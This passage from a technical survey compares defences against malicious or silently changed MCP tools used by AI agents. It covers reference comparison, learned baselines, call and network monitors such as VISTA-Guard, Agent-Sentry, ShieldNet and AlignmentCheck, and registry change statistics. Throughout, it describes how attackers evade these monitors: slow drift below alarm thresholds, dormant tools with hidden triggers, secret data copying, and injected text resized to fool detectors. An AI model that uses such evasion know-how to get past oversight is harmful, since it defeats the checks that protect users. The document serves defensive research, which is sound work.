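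Suppose `add_vat` starts adding a penny to every total, and the error grows by another penny each week. A fixed reference contains the exact total for each test call, so ProbeID would detect a difference in the first week. A learned baseline contains totals from many different invoices, perhaps from £20 to £9,000, so an error of a few pence would not stand out. If the monitor also keeps updating the baseline, the false totals become part of what it treats as normal.

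*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how quickly an attacker can shift such a baseline. The detector in the paper represents each observation as a point and raises an alarm when a new point is too far from the average of past points. An attacker who stays just inside the limit can shift the average a little each time.

The speed depends on how much the detector remembers. If it always gives the latest point the same weight, as with a memory of fixed length, the attacker's effort grows in proportion to the shift. If it remembers everything, each new point counts for less and the effort grows exponentially. Their update rules give these figures for a detector that starts with 100 honest observations:

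| Shift, in multiples of the alarm distance | Points needed, memory fixed at 100 | Points needed, unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | About 1,900 |
| 6 | 600 | About 40,000 |

Unlimited memory is safer, but it makes the detector slow to accept legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov show that a detector can strictly limit the shift if the attacker controls only a small share of the data. This helps when one attacker sends traffic to a busy website, but it doesn't carry over easily to tools, because a malicious server writes all of its own answers. The monitor would need data from elsewhere, such as a fixed reference or an independent server.

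Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, found a related limit on detection in simulated walking robots whose sensor readings slowly drifted from the true values. Detectors caught almost all drift above a certain rate and missed almost all drift below it. They never caught errors that swung back and forth around zero. One type of robot often fell over before any detector raised an alarm. Robots and MCP servers are too different for the numbers to transfer, but the experiment shows that slow drift can escape several types of detector at once.

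Nobody has measured this for SHIELD. Its benchmark includes gradual drift, but over at most 15 calls. *TrustShiftProbe* does not test an attacker who adjusts the pace of the drift to stay below the threshold, and leaves that case for future work.

A fixed reference doesn't stop every slow attack either. Detection depends on how many answers change, so an attacker could start with wrong answers on very few inputs. The experiment with one input in twenty showed that such a change can pass undetected, though the distance from the original reference grows as the attacker corrupts answers on more inputs.

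#### When the baseline begins

Both methods need a period of benign behaviour to learn from. *TrustShiftProbe* points out that an attacker who delays the attack to pass an initial review also gives the monitor a clean baseline. If the attack starts immediately, it may corrupt the baseline.

SHIELD builds a new baseline from the early calls of each session. This suits a server that becomes malicious partway through a task. But if an attacker replaces the server's code between sessions, the first answers in the next session are already false, and SHIELD would build its baseline from them. A baseline recorded when the server was admitted would still contain the old answers.

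A server that counts calls can change its behaviour before the reference is complete. Fogel's `productivity-suite` server changed after the third call, and ProbeID may send hundreds during recording. If a server changed its answers that early, the reference would contain false ones. Recording every answer twice would help if the server changed between the two rounds, because the answers would disagree.

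#### Deciding whether a change matters

*MCPShield* also learns from use, but it has a language model compare summaries of the tool's earlier and recent behaviour and score the drift from 1 to 5. The model is instructed not to treat change by itself as malicious, and to give a high score only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. This should reduce alarms about reworded error messages, but it makes the result depend on the model's judgement and on an honest description.

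The summary can include connections to new internet addresses, files the tool has written and programs it has started. A client can collect this evidence only where it can observe the server's process, usually on the user's own machine. The evidence could reveal some thefts that leave the tool's answers unchanged.

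## Monitoring the agent's tool calls

A monitor of tool calls checks the agent's actions for effects of a compromise, so it doesn't need information about when the compromise happened. Suppose a poisoned description leads Dana's assistant to send an invoice to a stranger. The call contains the same wrong address whether the attacker wrote the description in March, in May or a minute earlier.

A monitor can detect an attack only if the attack changes something the monitor observes. If `send_mail` secretly copies messages on its publisher's computer, a monitor that reads only the agent's calls cannot detect the copying.

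Monitoring tool calls requires a valid model of the agent's normal behaviour, which may come from the user's request, earlier sessions or labelled examples of attacks. Earlier sessions are a poor guide if the tool was already malicious during them. Even a sound model becomes outdated when the user gives the agent new kinds of work.

### Detecting harm and preventing it

What an alert can still achieve depends on when the monitor raises it. For Dana's invoice at 9:02, the possibilities are:

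| When the monitor checks | What it can examine | What an alert can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the client sends the call | The tool's name, the arguments and the session so far | The call itself |
| While the tool runs | Network traffic, if the tool runs on a machine the company controls | The loss of data that has not yet left |
| After the session | The full record of calls and results | Only later harm, for instance if the company removes the tool |

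SHIELD checks a tool's answer after the tool has acted, so it can keep a false answer from the agent but can't undo what the tool did, such as copying an invoice. *guardscope* (2026) studies which actions such controls check and distinguishes programs that observe an agent from gateways that enforce rules on its tool traffic. Microsoft's Foundry, for example, applies checks both when an agent calls a tool and when the tool responds.

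Prevention can work without detection. The argument restrictions that Lee and colleagues tested kept data from the attacker even when the agent called the malicious tool. When prevention does depend on a detector, mistakes are more disruptive. A false alarm before the call stops Dana's invoice, whereas one after the session takes up some of an analyst's time.

### Before the call: tools with a hidden condition

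*Trust No Tool* tests whether a monitor can stop a dormant tool at the last moment. The researchers turned 1,753 tasks from five existing collections into 7,012 malicious and harmless variants. After human checks and corrections, they ran their tests on 1,970 episodes.

In each episode, the agent tries the tool three times before making a final call. The malicious tool becomes harmful only if that final call meets a hidden condition. One search tool, for example, becomes harmful when the agent requests an export, turns off cross-checking and citations, and asks for either the latest results or exactly ten results. In the matching harmless episode, the agent leaves the safety settings on and doesn't request an export.

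The researchers' defence, VISTA-Guard, decides whether the final call may go ahead:

1. The agent sends three test calls. The first is an ordinary request, and the other two check whether the tool's answers are consistent.
2. A program counts warning signs in the answers, such as a result that refers to the wrong object.
3. The program also summarises the final call, including any settings that switch off a safety check.
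4. A language model trained for this purpose reads both summaries and assigns a probability to each of two labels, "high risk" and "low risk".
5. VISTA-Guard blocks the call if the risk score *r* reaches a threshold set on the training data, where

*r* = *P*(high risk) / (*P*(high risk) + *P*(low risk)).

| Method | Malicious calls accepted | Normal calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
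| VISTA-Guard with Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| The same Llama model, given only the final call | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| The same Llama model, given only the test calls | 12.8% | 41.1% |
| Word-frequency classifier with VISTA-Guard's input | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 22.2% | 80.4% |

The results for the Llama model show why the defence needs both kinds of evidence. An export with safety checks off may be legitimate, and so may a tool that gives an odd answer, but the combination is more suspicious. The share of normal calls that VISTA-Guard rejected also varied with the model, from 5% to 40% across the six tested.

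On 9,216 episodes with unfamiliar tools from two other benchmarks, VISTA-Guard accepted only 2.4% of malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of legitimate ones. At that rate, it would block about one in four of Dana's legitimate calls.

The malicious tools were also less dormant than the description suggests. In the worked example, the tool visibly returned altered data in two of the three test calls. If a tool passed all three tests, the final call would be the only evidence. When given only that call, the Llama model rejected nearly every normal call. The benchmark's records also include the identifier that each answer should have contained, which a real client would have to work out.

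A version of `send_mail` that copies only invoices above £10,000 would probably get past VISTA-Guard, because neither the test calls nor the final call would look unusual. The researchers did not study attackers who adapt to the defence, and leave this for future work.

### Before the call: limits learned from recorded runs

An agent built for one job tends to use its tools in similar ways each time. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of earlier runs to limit what the agent may do. It checks each call that has an outside effect, such as sending a message or deleting a file, before the tool runs.

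Agent-Sentry records where the value of each argument came from. An email address might come from Dana's request, from her own contact list or from an incoming message. An outsider can write only the incoming message, so an address from there deserves more suspicion. The system then applies up to three checks:

1. A classifier examines 17 features of the call, including the order of earlier calls and the sources of the arguments. It allows the call, blocks it or leaves it undecided.
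2. For an undecided call, the system looks up sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list from earlier harmless runs. It allows known values from trusted sources.
3. A language model compares any remaining call with the user's request and makes the final decision.

To train the classifier, a company would need recordings of both attacks and harmless runs. Sequeira and colleagues collected 5,380 runs from seven agents and replayed them through the system. It allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model, which kept the average delay under a tenth of a second per run.

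The limits were much less accurate for new kinds of work. When the researchers trained the system on their own runs and tested it on tasks from two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. Many of those tasks tell the agent to take payment details from a file, so the resulting call resembles one an attacker has planted, even though the user asked for it.

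The paper's abstract reports better figures for these two benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed. Those figures come from a version with hand-written checks that the researchers fitted to all the runs and then tested on the same runs. When they used separate runs for fitting and testing, that version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs.

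#### What trustworthy tools leave out

Agent-Sentry assumes that tool implementations are trustworthy. It is designed to stop hostile instructions in retrieved content, and its results don't show how well it would detect altered tools. For example, it would have no basis for blocking a call to a version of `send_mail` that secretly copies messages.

Agent-Sentry might do better against a poisoned description that replaces the customer's address with the attacker's, because the new address would have no trusted source. Sequeira and colleagues did not test this. Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to report where each value came from. It compares these reports with the text of earlier results, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on the model.

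Monitoring can also miss attacks that look like normal work. If Dana asks the assistant to pay a supplier's bill and it finds a convincing fake with the attacker's account number, the payment may pass every check because the assistant is doing what she asked with the document it found.

### While the tool runs

A tool with altered code can accept a normal call and return a correct answer while also doing something else. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for this other activity in the tool's network traffic. It is unrelated to SHIELD.

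One test set was built from 109 real MCP servers with 984 tools. A coding agent inserted malicious scripts into the tools' code without changing the tool definitions. The scripts carried out 29 kinds of attack, such as sending out data or searching the local network. In one case, a tool correctly reported the time in Kolkata while also copying a network device's settings.

ShieldNet works in three steps:

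1. A program on the user's machine decrypts the tool's web traffic, and another records the other data passing over the network.
2. ShieldNet turns the recordings into a list of events in order of time, such as looking up an internet address or sending a request.
3. A small language model, trained on about 6,000 examples, labels the list as harmless or as a particular type of attack.

The model had an F1 score of 0.995 and raised false alarms on 0.8% of harmless traffic recordings. Three scanners that inspect tools in advance had F1 scores of at most 0.17. GPT-5.2 scored below 0.03 when it read only the tools' inputs and outputs, as expected when the inserted code changes neither.

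F1 scores are a poor guide here because about 95% of the test cases were malicious. One older traffic detector scored 0.974 by flagging everything. ShieldNet's low false-alarm rate is more informative. That rate and its F1 score together imply that ShieldNet detects about 99% of attacks. If only 2% of tool calls were malicious, about 72% of its alerts would be correct.

The detector also did well on three types of attack left out of its training, with F1 scores between 0.949 and 0.982. However, each inserted script sent a harmless marker signal so that the researchers could confirm it had run. If the marker stayed in the traffic that ShieldNet read, the model may have partly learned to recognise it, which would make unfamiliar attacks look easier to detect than they are.

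#### What the network reveals

ShieldNet depends heavily on decrypting traffic. Without decryption, the share of harmless tools it flagged rose from 2.2% to 89.6%, because the model misclassified ordinary encrypted traffic as stolen data. A company that uses ShieldNet therefore has to let it read private traffic. ShieldNet also made interactions take about 21% longer.

Yuan and colleagues note that ShieldNet can't detect purely local actions, such as deleting a file. Its recording program also has to run where the tool runs, so it can't observe what a remote server sends elsewhere. Even with a local tool, ShieldNet might miss blind copies like those of `postmark-mcp`, because they went out through the user's normal mail service.

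In live use, ShieldNet checks the latest 100 events after every 50 new packets, the small units of data sent over a network. This can reveal a long theft while it is still happening. But a login key fits in a single packet, so it could be stolen before the next check. As described, ShieldNet raises an alert but does not block traffic automatically, so another program would have to cut the connection.

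### After the session

A monitor that runs after the session ends can examine every call and result together. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) describes such a detector, designed for audits and investigations. Its threat model includes a compromised MCP server that returns false answers, so it comes closer to covering altered tools than Agent-Sentry does.

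Zavrak represents each session as a graph in which every tool call is a point. Lines connect consecutive calls, and also any two calls where text from one's result reappears in the other's arguments. The main test set contained 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks.

The study measures performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The detector reached 0.640 using only tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments, and 0.917 using the meaning of the arguments and responses instead. The attacks mostly changed the content of the calls and responses, while the sequence of tools stayed much the same.

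The graph was unnecessary, because XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, reached 0.975 using the same text without the links. It found 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones.

The split between training and test data also made a large difference. The detector without text seemed to reach 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both sets, compared with 0.640 when the tasks were different. With shared tasks, it could use what it had learned about which tools belonged to which task to guess whether a session had been attacked.

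In one test run, the graph detector found 87% of sessions in which the attacker had changed both arguments and responses and 82% of those with only responses changed, but 37% of those with only arguments changed. Changing an argument was also the most successful attack pattern in *MCPTox*.

The main test set could make detection look easier than it is, because its attacked sessions all came from one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones came from eight. The detector may have partly learned to recognise GLM-4-Flash's style. On a second collection with far more tools and shorter sessions, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

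#### When few sessions are attacked

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven earlier evaluations. Between 16% and 86% of the samples in the test sets were attacks or other abnormal behaviour. None varied that share to see what would happen if attacks were rare.

The researchers then tested several detectors on finished sessions. Their attacker doesn't adapt to the detector and controls the text that tools return but not the tools themselves, so the results don't directly measure how well the detectors catch altered tools. A compromised tool that returned hostile instructions might leave a similar record, but one that secretly copied data might leave none.

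Most of the detectors were trained on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, was also tested, but without further training. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. It reads the user's request and the agent's actions, but not what the tools return.

The alert counts in this table follow from the reported rates, assuming 1,000 sessions of which 20 were hijacked:

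| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | Hijacks found | False alerts | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general behaviour | 0.879 | 15 | 188 | 0.473 |
| Sequence of tools | 0.936 | 14 | 44 | 0.513 |
| Words in the session | 0.999 | 15 | 0 | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 17 | 217 | 0.930 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 17 | 307 | 0.934 |

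An analyst using the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would have to check about 12 false alerts for every real hijack. That ratio depends on the company's mix of harmless sessions. If all of them were routine, 11.7% of the alerts would be correct, compared with only 3.9% if all of them resembled attacks, as some in AgentDrift do by design.

#### When the tools are new

A detector may perform worse when companies add tools that it wasn't trained on. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding the names of more and more tools. With every name hidden, the AUROC of the sequence detector fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while a simpler detector that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830. The more complex detectors lost their advantage over the simpler one when roughly half the calls went to unfamiliar tools.

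The sequence detector's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, because its training had never included an unknown tool. Hiding some tool names during training largely solved this problem. The false-alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, and the AUROC fell only to 0.794 when all the names were hidden.

#### When the benchmark changes

The detectors trained on AgentDrift, including the word-based detector that had been almost perfect there, did no better than guessing on AgentDojo. When trained on AgentDojo instead, the word-based detector reached 0.996 on that benchmark, so AgentDojo was not especially difficult.

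A detector can score well on either benchmark by learning clues that have little to do with how a hijacked agent behaves and are useless elsewhere. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of compromised sessions and in none of the harmless ones.

Attackers can also control some of the clues that detectors use. Several detectors relied on the length of the tools' responses. When the researchers changed the length of the injected text, the detection rate of the detector that used tool counts and general behaviour fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the changed text would still hijack an agent.

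AlignmentCheck worked on both benchmarks, perhaps because it compares actions with the user's request instead of learning patterns from one set of sessions. But Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the result on that benchmark may be optimistic. Even on AgentDojo, if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only about 10% of AlignmentCheck's alerts would be correct with Llama and 32% with Claude.

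AlignmentCheck is also unlikely to catch a tool that gives false answers without changing what the agent does. If `add_vat` returns the wrong total and the assistant puts it on an invoice, every action still serves the goal Dana set.

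## What each detector assumes about the time of compromise

Dana's company could inspect `send_mail` before accepting it, pin its definition, repeat test calls and monitor what the assistant does. These methods examine a tool at different times, so whether each one can catch an attack depends partly on when the attacker acts.

### Timing conditions

Let *c* be a tool's compromise time and *a* its activation time, when the compromise first affects what the agent does. Activation can't come before compromise, so *c* ≤ *a*. Let *r* be the time a client records a reference and *t* the time of a check.

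- A comparison can detect the compromise only if *r* < *c* ≤ *t*.
- An inspection can detect it only if *c* ≤ *t*.
- A monitor of the agent's behaviour can detect it only if *a* ≤ *t*.

A check just before a tool call still meets the monitor's condition, because the poisoned tool has already influenced the call the model wrote.

Even if the compromise happens when the detector assumes it will, the detector must examine something that the attack changes. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight in which MCP servers that users had pinned still fetched new dependencies without notice. A malicious dependency that arrived this way would come after the reference, as a comparison requires, but a detector that compared only version numbers would miss it because the server's version number would stay the same.

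Similarly, a monitor that reads only tool calls has nothing to examine if the compromise happens before the first call. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. They launched a data-stealing program and a clipboard hijacker on Windows before the agent made its first tool call.

The condition for comparisons also depends on what the client compares. Suppose `add_vat` has contained malicious code since 1 March but gives correct totals until 1 June. A fingerprint of the code saved on 10 March would still match in June, because it was taken from the malicious code. Test-call answers saved on the same day would no longer match. For a comparison of behaviour, *c* should therefore be the time when the behaviour first changes, which for a dormant tool may be months after publication.

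### Four cases

This table applies the conditions to the main methods. "Yes" means that detection is possible, not that it is likely.

| Method | Malicious from the start | Dormant | Changed between sessions | Changed within a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection at admission | Yes, if the text, code or trial reveals it | Only if the inspector finds or triggers the hidden condition | No | No |
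| Signature check with the expected publisher's key | Only if the tool comes from an impostor | Only if the tool comes from an impostor | Only if the attacker changes signed text without the key | Only if the attacker changes signed text without the key |
| Pinned definition | No | Only if the definition changes on activation | Yes, if the definition changes | Yes, if the definition changes and the client fetches it again |
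| Test answers recorded at admission | No | Only if later test calls meet the condition and earlier ones did not | Yes, if the test calls reach the changed behaviour | Only if the client repeats the tests after the change |
| Baseline learned during the session | No | Yes, if the tool activates after the baseline period and its answers look unusual | No, because the baseline contains the new behaviour | Yes, if the change follows the baseline period and the answers look unusual |
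| Monitoring of calls or network traffic | Yes, if the effect is observable | Yes, after activation, if the effect is observable | Yes, if the effect is observable | Yes, if the effect is observable |

Monitoring is the only method with a "Yes" in all four columns, but it can act only once the attack is under way. It may also have nothing to detect, since in the WebMCP timing tests some replacements came too late to affect the agent.

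The "No" entries for tools that were malicious from the start apply when the reference comes from the same tool. A reference from another source can still expose the attack. The publisher of `postmark-mcp` had copied code from Postmark's public repository, so comparing the package with that repository could have revealed the added line, even to someone who first installed the package after it turned malicious. This method works for tools that imitate a legitimate one, but not for original tools, because they have no clean version to compare against.

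### The most that a comparison can catch

A detector's recall is the share of all compromises that it detects. For a comparison detector,

recall = P(*c* > *r*) × P(detected | *c* > *r*) + P(*c* ≤ *r*) × P(detected | *c* ≤ *r*).

The last probability is zero, because a compromise that predates the reference is part of the reference. (A later edit by the attacker might still set off an alarm, but that would be a new change.) The detection probability for later compromises is at most 1, so

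recall ≤ P(*c* > *r*).

A comparison detector's recall therefore can't exceed the share of compromises that happen after its reference is recorded. More test calls or a better hash function can bring recall closer to this limit but can't raise the limit.

#### The OX Security figure

A report by OX Security, a security vendor, gives a rough idea of the most that detectors might catch by comparing a component with an earlier clean version. The company analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, agent skills (packaged instructions for agents) and packages from npm and PyPI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% were malicious in their first observed version, so they had no clean version to compare against.

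The article does not state what the 82% is a share of. The most likely reading is 82% of the MCP servers that OX flagged, because the surrounding figures concern MCP servers and the 82% is unlikely to refer to all of them. The article also does not give the number of flagged servers. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OX analysed over 15,000 MCP servers for an earlier study, but the later sample may be different.

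If the 82% applied to the tools a company uses, and the company recorded each reference at the first observed version, a detector that relied on those references could catch at most 18% of compromises. If it caught 90% of later compromises, it would catch about 16% of all compromises.

The share of tools that turn malicious after publication may be higher than 18%, for two reasons. First, OX may have first observed a server long after its publication. Someone who first looked at `postmark-mcp` on 18 September 2025 would have found it malicious, although it had already had more than a dozen clean releases. Second, OX could count only the compromises it detected. It found that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, where outsiders can't verify the code. If the code on such a server changed but the definition didn't, OX might never have flagged the server.

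For a particular company, though, the ceiling may be lower than the share of tools that turn malicious after publication, because the company records its reference when it admits a tool, and some tools will have turned malicious between publication and admission. The OX figure seems to count every server equally, regardless of how many users it has. If popular tools are more likely to start clean and change later, more than 18% of the compromises that users encounter could happen after the reference is recorded.

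#### How inspection changes the ceiling

A company that inspects tools before admitting them will reject some that are already malicious. Later changes then make up a larger share of the compromises that remain. If *p* is the original share of compromises that come after admission and *d* the detection rate of the inspection, the new ceiling for comparison is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

Connor, the detector that runs a server in a simulated host, had a detection rate of 91.1%. With that rate as *d* and 18% as *p*, the ceiling for the remaining compromises rises to about 71%. Connor's rate fell to 28.4% when it could not read the code, as would be the case with most remote servers, and at that rate the ceiling is only about 23%.

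Even with a perfect comparison detector, the two methods together would detect at most 93% of all compromises if the company could inspect the code, and at most 41% if it couldn't. If something close to the 82% figure applies to the company, it would gain more from better inspection of remote servers than from a more sensitive comparison.

### How often listed servers change

A comparison detector also flags harmless changes, so its usefulness depends on how common they are. Two studies have measured how often such changes occur in the official MCP registry.

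#### The registry census

*Same Name, Different Server* covers the whole registry as of August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address, and 40.6% had made at least one such change silently, keeping the same identifiers while the description or destination changed.

The census counts every rewritten description as a silent change, whether or not the rewrite is harmful. By that count, 36.4% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had a silent change. The share falls to about 17% if servers with only one version, which could not have changed between versions, are included.

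A more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) moved their remote address to a different host but kept their name in the registry. Most of these moves were probably routine, and the census doesn't claim that any was malicious. But a takeover would look the same to a client, and the protocol does not notify existing clients of the move.

Among servers that changed at all, the median time from first publication to first change was zero days. This time is measured from when the publisher lists the server, not from when a user installs it, so someone who installs it two months later may never see those early changes. The researcher's conclusion that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day is therefore too strong.

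The census also included a scan of source code for 14,353 of the servers, which found no overt tool poisoning. If the scanner misses nothing, the true rate is below about 0.027% with 95% confidence. However, the scanner checked only the tool definitions it could extract, which came from 4,238 repositories. Counting only those repositories, the limit is about 0.09%. The scanner also can't recognise disguised instructions, and a remote server may run different code from what is on GitHub.

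Ordinary weaknesses were much more common. The scanner reported a serious one in 11.1% of servers, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. Most of these servers were open to the network without authentication. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. The researcher thinks both are probably signs of careless maintenance, so a silent change is a reason to look more closely at a server but not evidence of an attack.

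Other scans produced different figures. *Exposed by Design* reports tool-poisoning findings for 47 of 414 live servers (11%). The census scanned source code rather than running servers and used a different detector, so comparing the two results doesn't show which is more accurate. Snyk found critical security problems in 13.4% of the agent skills it scanned, but that figure includes exposed passwords and keys as well as malware. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how many tools are malicious.

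#### Eighty-nine days of changes

The census compared published versions. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, instead used 120 snapshots of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers during that period.

About three-quarters of the servers never changed their entry, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers had changed their entry and 3.3% had changed the description. New servers changed most often. In a group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

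Because a few servers change repeatedly, it is easy to overestimate how many servers change. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If every server had the same chance of changing each day, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%,

which is three times the measured 11.9%.

Bharti also examined a scanner that uses a language model to judge registry descriptions. Of its 18,543 current verdicts, 747 applied to text that the registry no longer published. In 379 of these cases, the text was already out of date when the scanner judged it, because the scanner was using an old copy. The timing condition for inspection must therefore include the age of the copy as well as the time of the check, since a scanner can't detect a change made after its copy was taken.

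Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, because few servers had any history of such changes. He recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and the whole registry at regular intervals. About 39 descriptions change a day, so rechecking those is manageable. Checking the whole registry weekly would add about 2,700 checks a day.

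Bharti owns the scanner, which is a commercial service, but he released the registry data behind the main results.

#### Changes to the tools themselves

Both studies measured what the registry publishes, not the tool definitions a server sends to an agent. The descriptions Bharti tracked are summaries of at most 100 characters, and a server can change its tool list without updating its summary.

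Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers for *MCPEvol-Bench* and directly compared each server's original tools with those in its latest version. Publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%. These figures can't be converted into a monthly rate, because the servers' histories differ in length, but they suggest that registry summaries underestimate how often a pinned definition would change. ProbeID found that 7 of 59 tools changed their answers in eleven weeks, even with fixed versions, which suggests that the summaries also underestimate how often behaviour changes.

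### How many alarms would be false

Bharti's rates are still useful for a rough calculation. Suppose that a share *q* of a company's servers turns malicious each month and that each of these changes triggers one alarm. If harmless changes trigger *b* alarms per server per month, then

share of alarms that are correct = *q* / (*q* + *b*).

*b* has to count every change, rather than the number of servers that changed, because a client that accepts an update and saves a new reference will raise another alarm at the next update. Bharti measured 2.04 changed descriptions a day per 1,000 servers, or about 6 a month for a company with 100 servers. For changes to any part of the entry, the rate is 1.47% a day, or about 44 a month for the same company.

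Nobody has measured *q*, so the two values in this table are invented:

| What triggers an alarm | Harmless alarms per month, 100 servers | Correct alarms if 1 server in 1,000 turns malicious each month | Correct alarms if 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed description | 6 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Any change to the entry | 44 | 0.23% | 0.02% |

About 6% of the company's servers would have to turn malicious every month for half the description alarms to be correct. The table is also based on the assumption that the company's servers are typical of the registry. A company that used only long-established servers would have fewer alarms, since new ones change most.

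The 44 alarms would come from only about a dozen servers, so a user with consent fatigue could easily overlook a malicious change to one of them.

Alarms for rarer events are easier to handle but not necessarily more accurate. In the registry census, 370 servers moved to a different host a total of 441 times. If only one of those moves was a takeover, an alarm for every move would have been false 440 times.

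#### Inspecting what has changed

The company could instead treat each alarm as a reason to inspect the new version, running Connor whenever a description changes. Connor flagged 2 of 130 harmless servers in its main test. At that rate, harmless alarms would fall from 6 a month to roughly one a year, and Connor would still catch 91% of the malicious changes. If one server in 1,000 turned malicious each month, about half of the remaining alerts would be correct, compared with 1.6% before. If one in 10,000 did, about 9% would be correct.

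This combination works because the comparison reduces the number of versions to inspect, and the inspection determines whether a change is harmful. In practice it would probably work less well, because Connor needs the server's code and, if it wrongly flagged a harmless server once, might repeat the false alert after every update. The company would also miss any malicious change that didn't alter the description, as in `postmark-mcp`.

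### How a benchmark's timing can favour one method

The ceiling applies to benchmarks as well as deployments. A comparison detector can reach 100% detection on a benchmark that places every compromise after the reference, but it can't catch anything if the benchmark places them all before it.

In an invented example, a scanner inspects each tool once, at admission, and catches 70% of those that are already malicious. A comparison detector records its reference at the same time and catches 90% of later changes. Their overall recall depends on the mix of attacks:

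| Share of compromises after admission | Scanner | Comparison detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 18% | 57% | 16% |
| 44% | 39% | 40% |
| 100% | 0% | 90% |

Both detectors are the same in every row, but a researcher would recommend the scanner based on the first row alone and the comparison based on the last row alone.

Published benchmarks resemble these two extremes. In the main benchmark of *ProbeID*, the reference always comes from the genuine tool, so it is clean. This is a reasonable way to test whether behaviour can identify a tool, but the 95.6% success rate does not cover tools that were already malicious when the client recorded the reference. *ProbeID* states this limit.

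*MalTool* has the opposite design. Scanners receive malicious tools without earlier versions, so a detector that compares versions would have nothing to compare them with. But the researchers made thousands of these tools by inserting code into real ones, so clean originals existed. If they had supplied these as earlier versions, the collection could also have tested rug-pull detection.

*TrustShiftProbe* also favours comparison, since every attack in it follows a period of honest answers.

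Liu and colleagues point out that existing MCP benchmarks assume that tools never change. Such a benchmark contains no harmless updates, so a detector that raises an alarm at every change has no false alarms on it. In the registry, the same detector would raise dozens of false alarms a month for every 100 servers.

#### What a fair test would vary

A fair test would use the same attacks at different times and add harmless changes. It would vary:

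- **The compromise time.** The same malicious change should appear before the reference, between sessions and within a session.
- **The delay before activation.** Some tools should act at once, and others only after a date, a number of calls or a particular request.
- **The pace of the change.** Shen and colleagues list gradual drift as a form of rug pull, in which no single step is large enough to raise an alarm.
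- **What changes.** A test that always rewrites the description favours pinning, and one that changes only the code favours methods that observe behaviour.
- **Harmless updates.** These should affect some of the attacked tools as well as clean ones, so that a detector can't treat any change as proof of an attack.

Harmless updates that could be used to test detectors already exist. Liu and colleagues identified 11 types of change in real servers, such as adding a tool or tightening the limits on an argument, and had a language model apply them to 123 servers. They were measuring how well agents cope with updates, and found that GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse on the changed servers. Someone could add malicious updates to the same histories and test whether a detector can tell them from the harmless ones.

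Each detector should receive only the information it would have had at the time. A pin needs the first accepted definition, and a scanner needs the version available on the day of the scan. Neither should be given information about which version the researchers consider clean.

The results should then give a separate detection rate for each timing, along with the number of false alarms per server per month. A pooled score hides the mix of attacks that produced it. With separate rates *R*ᵢ, a company can estimate its own recall as

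recall = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*R*ₙ,

where *w*ᵢ is the share of compromises that it expects with each timing. If better data later show that the OX figure was too high or too low, the company can change the weights without repeating the tests.
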